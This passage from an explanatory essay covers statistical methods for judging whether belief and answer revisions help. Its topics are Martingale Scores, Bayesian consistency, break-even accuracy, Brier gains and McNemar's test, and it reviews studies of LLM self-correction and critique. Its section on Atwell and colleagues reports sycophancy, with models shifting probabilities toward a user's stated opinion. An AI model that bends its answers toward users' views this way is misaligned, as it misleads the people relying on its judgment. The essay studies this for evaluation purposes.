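E[*b*(after) − *b*(before) | *b*(before) = *p*] = 0, for every *p*.

Knowing the present belief shouldn't help anyone predict the average revision. The direction of the next revision can still be predictable, though people often state the rule as if it couldn't be. The forecast above is more likely to rise than to fall, but the falls are larger. Likewise, a forecast that something will happen before a deadline may rationally fall a little in most weeks when nothing happens, because it would jump if the event occurred. The same property also underlies a theorem that debate among models may leave their expected correctness unchanged.

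He and colleagues turned the property into a test by collecting many pairs of beliefs and fitting a straight line:

*b*(after) − *b*(before) = β₁ · *b*(before) + β₀ + error.

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. A score of zero is consistent with rational updating. A positive score means that beliefs that start higher tend to be revised more upward, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that they tend to be revised more downward.

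The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and on the conference submissions. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned alone, step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for submissions and 0.103 for opinions. On an opinion question, the expected revision after one step is therefore about 0.05 higher for a belief that starts at 0.9 than for one that starts at 0.4, and this effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. But when two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

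In forecasting, combinations whose scores were further from zero also had worse Brier scores. A combination with a score of zero would do slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 would do worse. He et al. therefore propose using the score as a stand-in for accuracy when the answers are unknown. They couldn't demonstrate the same link for conference submissions, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions. They may be right, but the link may also be weaker outside forecasting. A stand-in would be most useful on matters of opinion, but it can't be checked there because no answers exist.

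The score can also miss some problems. A model that never revises anything scores zero even if all its beliefs are false. So does a population in which a persuader raises every belief by 10 points, because a uniform shift changes β₀ but not the slope. Such a shift violates the martingale property, and an evaluator would catch it by also checking the average revision. Random error in the first measurement lowers the score through regression to the mean, which can hide real entrenchment.

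A high Martingale Score can also accompany an improvement. For example, an underconfident model might at first give 70% to claims that are true 90% of the time and 30% to claims that are true 10% of the time. After more reasoning, it moves to 90% and 10%. Its Martingale Score is 1, almost ten times the average He and colleagues found for opinions, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. The predictable revision shows that the first answer was poor, and the second may still be better.

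Atwell and colleagues test whether each revision is the right size. They ask a model how probable a claim *X* is, and how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should hold after seeing the evidence:

P\*(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*) (1 − P(*X*))].

With the numbers from the product launch, the result is 80%. The model's Bayesian error is the gap between this figure and the probability it states. Atwell and colleagues then add an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. Any opinion may carry some information, so they define sycophancy as the extra amount the model's probability moves when the opinion is the user's. If a model puts a claim at 50% with the third party's opinion in the prompt, the average extra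 movement would take GPT-4o-mini to about 52% and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, to about 76%.

Sycophancy didn't always make the models less consistent. GPT-4o-mini had a typical Bayesian error of about 20 percentage points before the user gave an opinion. The opinion increased the error by about 10 points when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it by about 10 when the model had underreacted. Overall, the error hardly changed. Atwell and colleagues describe the reductions as right for the wrong reason, like the model's acceptance of a lucky guess about the painting.

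Because the standard is consistency with the model's own probabilities, it can't detect a false starting belief or a bad reading of the evidence. Someone who thinks official denials are more likely when there is a cover-up can follow Bayes' rule and grow more convinced of a cover-up with each denial. The calculation also leaves out the information in the user's opinion, so a model that rightly defers to a well-informed user may look less rational. Comparing the user with a third party only partly solves this, because users often know more about their own situation than a stranger would.

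### What frequent updating shows

How often and how much people revise their beliefs is also a clue to how good their judgment is. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Less skilled forecasters tended to revise rarely and in large steps, or to restate their first forecast.

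This is a correlation across people, and the frequent updaters also tended to know more about the subject, look up more information and be more open-minded. Any of these differences could explain both their frequent updating and their better forecasts. An experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers report in Scientific American that they gave a randomly chosen half of the forecasters an hour of training, and that the trained group then updated in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate. But they randomized the training, not the style of updating, so the training could have improved accuracy in some other way.

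Even if the habit helps on average, it doesn't make each revision an improvement. A forecaster who moved 2 points up or down at random every day would update constantly in small steps, and each move would make their expected Brier score 0.0004 worse. For a rational forecaster, more movement implies a larger expected gain in Brier score, but a single warranted revision can still move the forecast away from the truth. If the company in the earlier example is going to launch its product, there is a 20% chance that no leak appears and the forecaster correctly drops from 60% to 30%. Small steps can also be too small, as when a candidate withdraws from an election and the forecast that they will win should fall almost to zero at once.

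## Calculating whether the changes helped

Suppose an evaluator has a first answer, a final answer and the correct answer for every question in a study. Let *a* be the starting accuracy, *c* the recovery rate (the share of wrong first answers that became right) and *k* the harm rate (the share of right first answers that became wrong). Wrong first answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so helpful changes raise accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c*. Right first answers make up *a* of the total, so harmful changes lower it by *ak*. No other change affects accuracy, so:

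Net accuracy change = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

### What a count can show

In both versions of this invented study, people answer 1,000 questions with two options each, get 600 right at first and change 200 answers.

| | Most changes help | Most changes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 150 | 50 |
| Right → wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Recovery rate | 37.5% (150 of 400) | 12.5% (50 of 400) |
| Harm rate | 8.3% (50 of 600) | 25% (150 of 600) |
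| Right at the end | 700 | 500 |
| Net accuracy change | +10 points | −10 points |

With two options, every change either helps or harms. If *r* is the answer change rate and *s* is the share of changes that help, accuracy gains *rs* and loses *r*(1 − *s*), so:

Net accuracy change = *r*(2*s* − 1).

In the first version, this is 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.1, or 10 points. Because 2*s* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, an answer change rate of 20% means accuracy moved by at most 20 points. Accuracy rose only if *s* is above one half, which the count doesn't show.

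Sometimes the count and the starting accuracy are enough to show that accuracy fell. Suppose people start with 90% of their answers right and change 25% of their answers. Only 10% of the answers were wrong to begin with, so at most 10% can be recoveries and at least 15% must be harmful changes. Accuracy therefore falls by at least 5 points. In general, it must fall whenever the answer change rate is more than twice the initial error rate.

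If a paper reports the answer change rate and the net change, a reader can also use the two-option formula in reverse to find the rates of helpful and harmful changes. The helpful rate is (answer change rate + net change) / 2, and the harmful rate is (answer change rate − net change) / 2. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions had an answer change rate of 38.3% and a net change of −7.5 points, so the harmful rate is (38.3 + 7.5) / 2 = 22.9%, which matches the figure they published.

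With more than two options, some changes replace one wrong answer with another. Let *w* be the share of all answers that changed in this way, and let *s* be the share of the remaining changes that help. Then:

Net accuracy change = (*r* − *w*)(2*s* − 1).

If 100 of the 200 changes help, 40 harm and 60 replace one error with another, accuracy rises by 6 points. A reader who doesn't know *w* can no longer use the totals to calculate how many changes helped and how many harmed.

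### The break-even point

The intervention helps when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ak*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. In the first version of the study it is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.083), or about 82%, well above the starting accuracy of 60%. If the same rates held for a group that started at 90% accuracy, 1,000 answers would include, on average, 37.5 helpful changes and 75 harmful ones. Accuracy would fall by 3.75 points, even though the recovery rate is four and a half times the harm rate.

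This effect can make a model look worse at revising than it is. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models the same school maths questions twice. Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. But the published rates imply a break-even point of about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo and about 84% for Llama. If each model had kept its rates but started at 71%, both would have improved.

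Recovery and harm rates depend on the questions, so they may not hold at a different starting accuracy. On an easy set, the few questions the model first gets wrong may be unusually hard, and a second attempt seldom fixes those answers. The break-even point is therefore most reliable for starting accuracies near the one at which the evaluator measured the rates. It also has sampling error. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) estimated it at 74.2% for a small model that started at 76.6% and then met an objection from the user. The model's accuracy fell by 1.2 points, as the rule predicts for a model that starts above break-even, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 2.4.

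For comparison, suppose a model abandons a fixed share of its answers, whether right or wrong, and picks one of the other options at random. With *m* options, a changed wrong answer becomes right with probability 1/(*m* − 1), so the recovery rate is the harm rate divided by *m* − 1. The break-even point is then 1/*m*, or 50% for two options and 25% for four. Random changes therefore lower the accuracy of any model that started above chance.

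The break-even point also predicts where repeated revision leads. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assumed that the two rates stay constant from round to round. In the notation used here, with *a*\* for the break-even point, accuracy after *t* rounds is:

*a*\* + (1 − *c* − *k*)ᵗ (*a* − *a*\*).

With the rates from the first version of the study, a group that starts at 60% rises to 70%, 75%, then 78%, and eventually settles at 82%. A group that starts at 90% falls towards the same 82%. Yang and colleagues call this value an upper bound, which is correct only for models that start below it. They estimated the rates from a single round of revision and found that the formula closely matched accuracy over five rounds. In each round, the model saw only its latest answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation it would also see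 the earlier ones, which could change the rates.

### Scoring probabilities

For a stated probability, the Brier score replaces right and wrong. Let *p*₀ be the first probability, *p*₁ the second, and *t* the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The Brier gain is the old score minus the new one:

(*p*₀ − *t*)² − (*p*₁ − *t*)² = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(2*t* − *p*₀ − *p*₁).

Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.15 if the claim is true and worsens it by 0.45 if it is false. The mean shift would be 30 percentage points either way, and the count of people who changed sides would be zero.

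If a share *q* of such claims are true, the average gain is 0.3 × (2*q* − 1.5), which is positive only when *q* is above 75%, the midpoint between 60% and 90%. If a persuader is right 70% of the time, moving people from 60% to 90% would therefore make their scores worse on average, while moving them from 60% to 70% would improve them.

### When counting and scoring agree

The answer change rate equals the gain in accuracy if everyone starts out wrong and there are only two options, because every change then corrects a wrong answer. If everyone starts out right, the rate equals the loss in accuracy, however many options there are. Pushback tests that keep only correct first answers can therefore measure damage by counting changes.

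The measures also agree if the persuader is always right, as the AI was on the factual claims in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The compliance rate then equals final accuracy, and moving a probability towards the persuader's side always improves its Brier score. The plain answer change rate is still misleading, because it includes people who moved away from the persuader.

A persuader who is usually right can still lower people's accuracy overall. If accuracy rises by *G* points when the persuader argues for right answers and falls by *L* points when they argue for wrong ones, they must be right more than *L* / (*G* + *L*) of the time to help overall. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, *G* was 12.2 and *L* was 15.1 for Claude, so the threshold is about 55%.

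Finally, the measures agree on average if people's beliefs are calibrated and they update by Bayes' rule. The proof takes two steps. Consider all the cases in which someone moved from *p*₀ to *p*₁. For a calibrated Bayesian, a share *p*₁ of those claims are true, so the average value of *t* is *p*₁. Putting *p*₁ in place of *t* in the formula for the Brier gain gives:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(2*p*₁ − *p*₀ − *p*₁) = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

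The expected gain therefore equals the expected squared movement. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a Bayesian sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. Their belief moves from 50% to either 80% or 20%, so the squared movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Their Brier score was 0.25 before the signal. Afterwards, it is 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.16, so the expected gain is also 0.09.

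The equality fails if the person misjudges how reliable the signal is.

| How reliable the person thinks the signal is | Belief after the signal | Squared movement | Expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (underreaction) | 65% or 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 80% (correct) | 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 95% (overreaction) | 95% or 5% | 0.2025 | 0.0675 |

The person who overreacts has nine times as much squared movement as the one who underreacts, but both gain the same amount. Measuring learning by movement would therefore rank the person who overreacts first.

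Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee the equality either. Suppose someone sees two independent signals, each 80% reliable, and bases each reported belief only on the latest one. Both reports are calibrated, because claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. But the second report is no more accurate on average than the first, so the expected gain is zero, while the average squared movement between the reports is 0.115. A Bayesian would have combined the signals and returned to 50% when they conflicted.

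### Comparing movement with certainty

A person's own beliefs can reveal some of these errors even when the right answers are unknown. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, define the uncertainty of a belief *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. This is also a calibrated person's expected Brier score. They show that a Bayesian's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever evidence arrives. So people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

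The result follows from the martingale property, under which a rational person's average revision from any given belief is zero. For a single revision, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to:

(2*p*₀ − 1)(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

Given *p*₀, the second bracket averages zero, so the whole expression does too. When movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, beliefs tend to move back towards 50%.

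The same relation holds for the total over several revisions. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and an observer states the probability of two heads. The observer starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0%, a squared movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

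This limits how much a rational person's beliefs can swing on average. If a person starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, the sum of their squared belief changes can't average more than 0.25, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. About eight swings between 10% and 90% would exceed that. For larger datasets, the test averages the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over many revisions and checks whether that average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

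In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6% too much, and 1.2% too much after the researchers removed very small trades. A baseball website's win probabilities moved 7% too little, although they were well calibrated. The site's algorithm looked up how often teams had won from similar positions and ignored how each game had reached its position.

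Random error in reported beliefs also creates excess movement. To explain the forecasters' result, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Errors of that size are more plausible in a persuasion study where people drag a slider after each message.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such errors when they tested five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments. Another model estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning. Beliefs moved too much in response to new results, mostly after the first batch. Uncorrected errors would also look like overreaction, so this finding depends on the correction having removed enough of them. In contrast, He and colleagues had found entrenchment,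 but in models that were reasoning without new data.

People may not overreact consistently either. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. A persuader with a weak argument could therefore change beliefs more than the argument warrants, while one with a strong argument could change them too little.

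The test has a serious limitation for persuasion studies: if *p*₀ is 50%, the expression above is zero whatever the person does next. All three people in the table of reactions pass, even the one who overreacts by going to 95%, because that person's uncertainty falls by exactly the amount of the movement. An evaluator who knows the outcome can add it to the record as a final belief of 0% or 100%. The overreacting person's total movement then averages 0.385, well above the initial uncertainty of 0.25. But an evaluator who knows the outcome can also calculate the Brier gain directly.

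### Could the net change be luck?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the number of helpful changes with the number of harmful ones. If an intervention has no effect on average accuracy, a change in correctness is equally likely to go in either direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes a hypothetical case with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 errors and introduces 1. Nine coin tosses have 512 equally likely sequences, and 20 of them are split at least that unevenly in either direction, so the *p*-value is 0.039. The 11 problems on which correctness stayed the same do not affect the *p*-value.

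The number of changes matters as well as their proportions. In the study with 150 helpful changes and 50 harmful ones, luck can't plausibly explain the result. A study with only 40 questions could have the same 10-point gain from 6 helpful changes and 2 harmful ones, but the *p*-value would be 0.29.

Some evaluators use a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. *ARGORA* (2026), a paper on a system where models argue before settling on an answer, tests only whether arguing fixes more errors than it introduces. A two-sided test is safer for an intervention that could plausibly do harm.

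Evaluators sometimes treat accuracy before and after as if it came from two unrelated groups. This throws away the information that most answers stayed the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that for a model near 50% accuracy with 10% of its results changing, the mistake overstates the margin of error by a factor of about 2.2. The correct standard error for *N* independent questions is:

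√{[*h* + *d* − (*h* − *d*)²] / *N*},

where *h* and *d* are the shares of all answers that changed helpfully and harmfully. For the 1,000-question study it is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval around the 10-point gain runs from about 7 to 13 points.

The count is useful here because more changes make the net figure noisier. With the method in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a study needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point net change if 5% of results change, and about 3,900 if 20% change. For gains in Brier score, Kotawala recommends a paired *t*-test or a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty.

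All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 100 people each answer 10 questions, someone who trusts the chatbot may change several answers at once, so the 1,000 answers give less information than answers from 1,000 different people. Resampling people instead of individual answers accounts for this. Related questions cause the same problem. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard and found that the test was too small to reliably distinguish the models in four of the pairs. Accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject raised that to six pairs.

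A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an intervention is harmless. To show harmlessness, an evaluator must choose in advance the largest change that would be unimportant, then test whether the true change lies within that margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that compressed models (versions altered to run more cheaply) matched their originals, and found none with such a margin stated in advance.

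If the true net change is zero and 20% of results change, a study needs about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 2 points of zero. Singh's formula gives about 3,100, but a sample of that size has only a 60% chance, because the estimate can fall outside the acceptable range in either direction.

### When the net change is zero

A net change of zero may mean that revision did almost nothing. In Zhang's study, the model OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 of 1,319 maths problems right before and after revision. Its checking step had kept the first answer on 1,301 of the problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also had almost no net change, but only because its gains and losses nearly cancelled.

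Much larger changes can cancel out too. Singh used published results to compare compressed models with their originals 1,707 times. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, about a third of the results changed: 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test correctly gives a *p*-value of 1 here, because nothing suggests that one model is more accurate.

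In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues proposed counting these "flips" as a sign that compression has damaged a model. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without compression, so not every flip can be treated as damage. But someone who relies on a model for a particular kind of question still needs to know how many more answers changed than would have changed without compression.

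Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out. If a critique corrects 50 answers about chemistry and makes 50 correct answers about history wrong, the net change is zero and McNemar's test detects no effect. Simulations in *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI for bias, show that the test almost never detects an effect whose direction alternates from case to case. Separate results for each subject would reveal both effects, provided the evaluator chose the subjects before looking at the data.

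Changes that cancel out in overall accuracy may still be useful. With 150 helpful changes and 150 harmful ones among 1,000 answers, a perfect filter that accepted only the helpful ones would raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. A filter could not raise accuracy if no answers had changed.

### When harm costs more than recovery

Net accuracy treats one harmful change as exactly offsetting one helpful change. Zhang proposes a weight, λ, for the cost of a harmful change relative to the benefit of a helpful one. Leaving aside the cost of running the model again, the value of the intervention becomes:

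(1 − *a*)*c* − λ*ak*,

and the break-even point becomes *c* / (*c* + λ*k*). In the study with 150 helpful changes and 50 harmful ones, the intervention is worthwhile only if λ is below 3. At exactly 3, the break-even point is 60%, which is where the group started. Zhang's own experiments use a weight of 1.

Setting λ above 1 needs a justification. If only the final answer matters, an error is equally bad whether the person started out right or wrong, and λ should be 1. Someone might choose a higher weight because they consider causing an error worse than failing to correct one, or because people who give up right answers for wrong ones will stop trusting the system.

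Some kinds of error often do more harm than others. Suppose an AI adviser persuades doctors to withdraw 20 false cancer diagnoses and 5 correct ones. The doctors are now right in 15 more cases, but if a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the adviser prevents 20 units of harm and causes 50. Changing a correct all-clear to a false alarm would cause only 1 unit of harm, so a single λ for all harmful changes would be wrong here. The evaluator should instead assign a weight to each kind of final error according to its harm and compare the totals before and after the advice, preferably with weights chosen before seeing which changes the adviser caused.

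## Models revising their own answers, alone or with a critique

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reconsiders and answers again. Most studies of this report whether accuracy improved. Critique studies, which add comments on the first answer, often report only how many flaws the critic found.

### Early results and what explained them

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again based on the review. After two rounds of review on school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On commonsense questions with five options, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

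Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures. In some of them, the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. This fixes the harm rate at zero, so accuracy cannot fall. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the commonsense questions. But a program that picked at random among the options not yet tried would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

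Another gain came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the text had to include a set of given concepts, and the prompt asking for feedback explained the task more fully than the first prompt. With those prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1.

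Revision also takes several calls to the model, and those calls could instead produce independent answers. In the same paper, a version of GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the maths problems right with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine answers. A revision procedure that makes nine calls should therefore be compared with that vote.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed much of the decline on the wording of the request. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it said that snakes live in other places too and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when simply asked to verify the answer. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may similarly hint that something is wrong.

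With neutral wording and the temperature at zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions hardly changed. The best result was a rise from 75.9% to 76.5%, or seven more right answers out of 1,221. The wording therefore seems to explain most of GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy, but correcting it produced little practical gain. The wording also doesn't explain every decline. Huang and colleagues also told Llama 2, an older open model, that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and its accuracy on a sample of the same questions still fell from 64.0% to 37.5%.

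### Training models to correct themselves

None of those models had been trained specifically to revise their answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving its own answer on a second attempt. On competition maths problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Most of the improvement in revising came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Those changes fell from 15.8% with the original model to 1.4% with the trained one, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

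The same paper shows why a test of revision should include some first answers that are already correct. A rival method, which trained a model on pairs of first and corrected answers, did nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written in advance. But when the model had to revise its own programs, some of which already worked, it did worse than it had before the training. The paper attributes this to training on answers that the model hadn't produced itself.

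Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, trained small models to alternate between solving and checking. The model writes a verdict after each solution, then stops if the verdict is "correct" and tries again if it is "incorrect". After training on 3,111 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on a set of 500 competition problems.

Most of that 30-point rise doesn't depend on teaching separate solving and checking steps, because the same model reached 80.2% after training on a similar number of long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The rise therefore doesn't measure self-correction. Comparing the trained models' first and final answers gives better evidence. A further stage of reinforcement learning made the models correct more of their wrong first answers and change fewer of their right ones to wrong ones.

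Many current models already check their work before they give a first answer, so a separate second pass has fewer errors to find and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

### A study of 29 open models

Zhang tested revision on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), the school maths problems, and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

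These totals don't show the size of the declines. One large model lost 0.15 points on BoolQ, about five questions out of 3,270, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4% on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B gained 27.6 points on the same test.

The table gives the changes for four models.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change |
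|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, and the one that lost accuracy had the lower harm rate. It lost accuracy because it started with so many right answers that it was already slightly above its break-even point of about 87%. It made 122 helpful and 159 harmful changes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.03).

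The largest gain in the table was for Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems, where it got only 17.4% right at first. Ma and colleagues measured 84.4% for the same model on the same test, so something in Zhang's set-up probably held back the first answers. Revision may have recovered part of that loss, as it did with the poor first prompt in the writing task. If the model's recovery and harm rates stayed the same from a start of 84.4%, revision would lower its score by about 11 points.

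The rule for accepting a revision also affects the measured change. The prompt told OLMo-3-7B, the model with no net change on maths, to act as a verifier and reply "keep" or "change". The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the procedure kept another 432 by default. The lack of net change is mainly a result of this rule, and is weak evidence of whether the model could have corrected its errors.

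The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the length limit before it finished reasoning in 650 of the 1,319 first attempts and 546 of the revisions. The program then prompted the model for a final answer, so some of the model's answer changes may reflect where its reasoning was cut off.

Zhang also compared five instructions on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping their first answers fixed. The instructions ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones, so accuracy fell as the answer change rate rose.

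### Deciding when to revise

Revision would be more useful if a system could identify which answers to reconsider. Zhang trained simple classifiers, called gates, to do this. A gate uses features of the first answer, including the model's confidence and whether the answer had the expected format. From questions with known answers, it learns which features tend to precede helpful and harmful changes. The system then asks the model to revise a new answer only if the gate classifies it as worth revising.

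A gate has to beat two simpler policies. It must let through more helpful changes than harmful ones to beat keeping every first answer, and it must block more harmful changes than helpful ones to beat revising every answer.

| Model and test | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
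| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made revision helpful rather than harmful for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, revising with the gate improves on the first answers by a similar amount, but revising everything gives nearly the same result. In the last two rows, the gate blocked revisions that would have helped.

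Zhang then chose one of the three policies for each model and test. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer. The gains from gates are provisional, because Zhang couldn't always confirm that the questions used to evaluate a gate were separate from those used to build it. The study also left out the leading commercial models, whose recovery and harm rates could be quite different.

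A gate saves computing time because it decides whether to revise before the revision is generated. A system could instead generate every revision and then choose between the two answers, which would give it more information but take more computing time.

### When good correction rates produce no gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing correction methods. It reports a "correction rate" and a "misjudgment rate", its names for the recovery and harm rates, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two methods. In CoVe, the model writes questions to check its answer and then answers them. In RARR, it searches for evidence and revises its answer based on what it finds, so RARR isn't strictly self-correction.

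Overall, CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong, while RARR corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. Tie and colleagues concluded that both methods correct errors effectively with few misjudgments. The results are more mixed when the rates for each test are combined with Claude's starting accuracy.

| Test | Right at first | CoVe: recovery, harm | Implied net change | RARR: recovery, harm | Implied net change |
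|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6%, 8.1% | +18.8 points | 30.7%, 5.5% | +19.0 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 81.3% | 36.0%, 8.0% | +0.2 points | 49.3%, 4.3% | +5.7 points |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 88.3% | 52.1%, 6.7% | +0.2 points | 51.3%, 4.5% | +2.0 points |

CoVe had its highest recovery rate and lowest harm rate on HotpotQA, but the implied gain there is close to zero. Its recovery rate was lowest on GPQA, yet the implied gain there is by far the largest, because Claude initially got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

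The implied changes are only approximate, because Tie and colleagues took the right and wrong answers from several models, and Claude may recognise another model's mistakes more easily than its own. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, gained little from further correction. They suggest that it already corrects itself while producing its first answer. Its high starting accuracy would also limit the gain.

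### Choosing an answer or writing one

The format of a question affects how often a model changes its answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and the other was about common misconceptions. The models reviewed their answers for up to five rounds.

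On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. On open-ended questions, they changed their answers far more often. Many of the early changes were corrections, but harmful changes became more common in later rounds. In both formats, accuracy mostly levelled off after the first or second round.

An evaluator who counted only changes might conclude that the models were better at reconsidering open-ended answers. The count would also keep rising in later rounds that added little or no accuracy. Inconsistent scoring may explain part of the difference between the formats, because another model judged the open-ended answers.

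However, multiple-choice answers aren't always stable. The commonsense questions on which GPT-3.5 collapsed were also multiple-choice, but GPT-3.5 had been asked to find problems with its answers, while Rahmani and colleagues only told their models to review their previous responses.

### Three ways to measure a critique

A critique study can count the flaws a critic points out, count the revisions that follow, or measure whether the answers improve. These measures can rank two critics differently.

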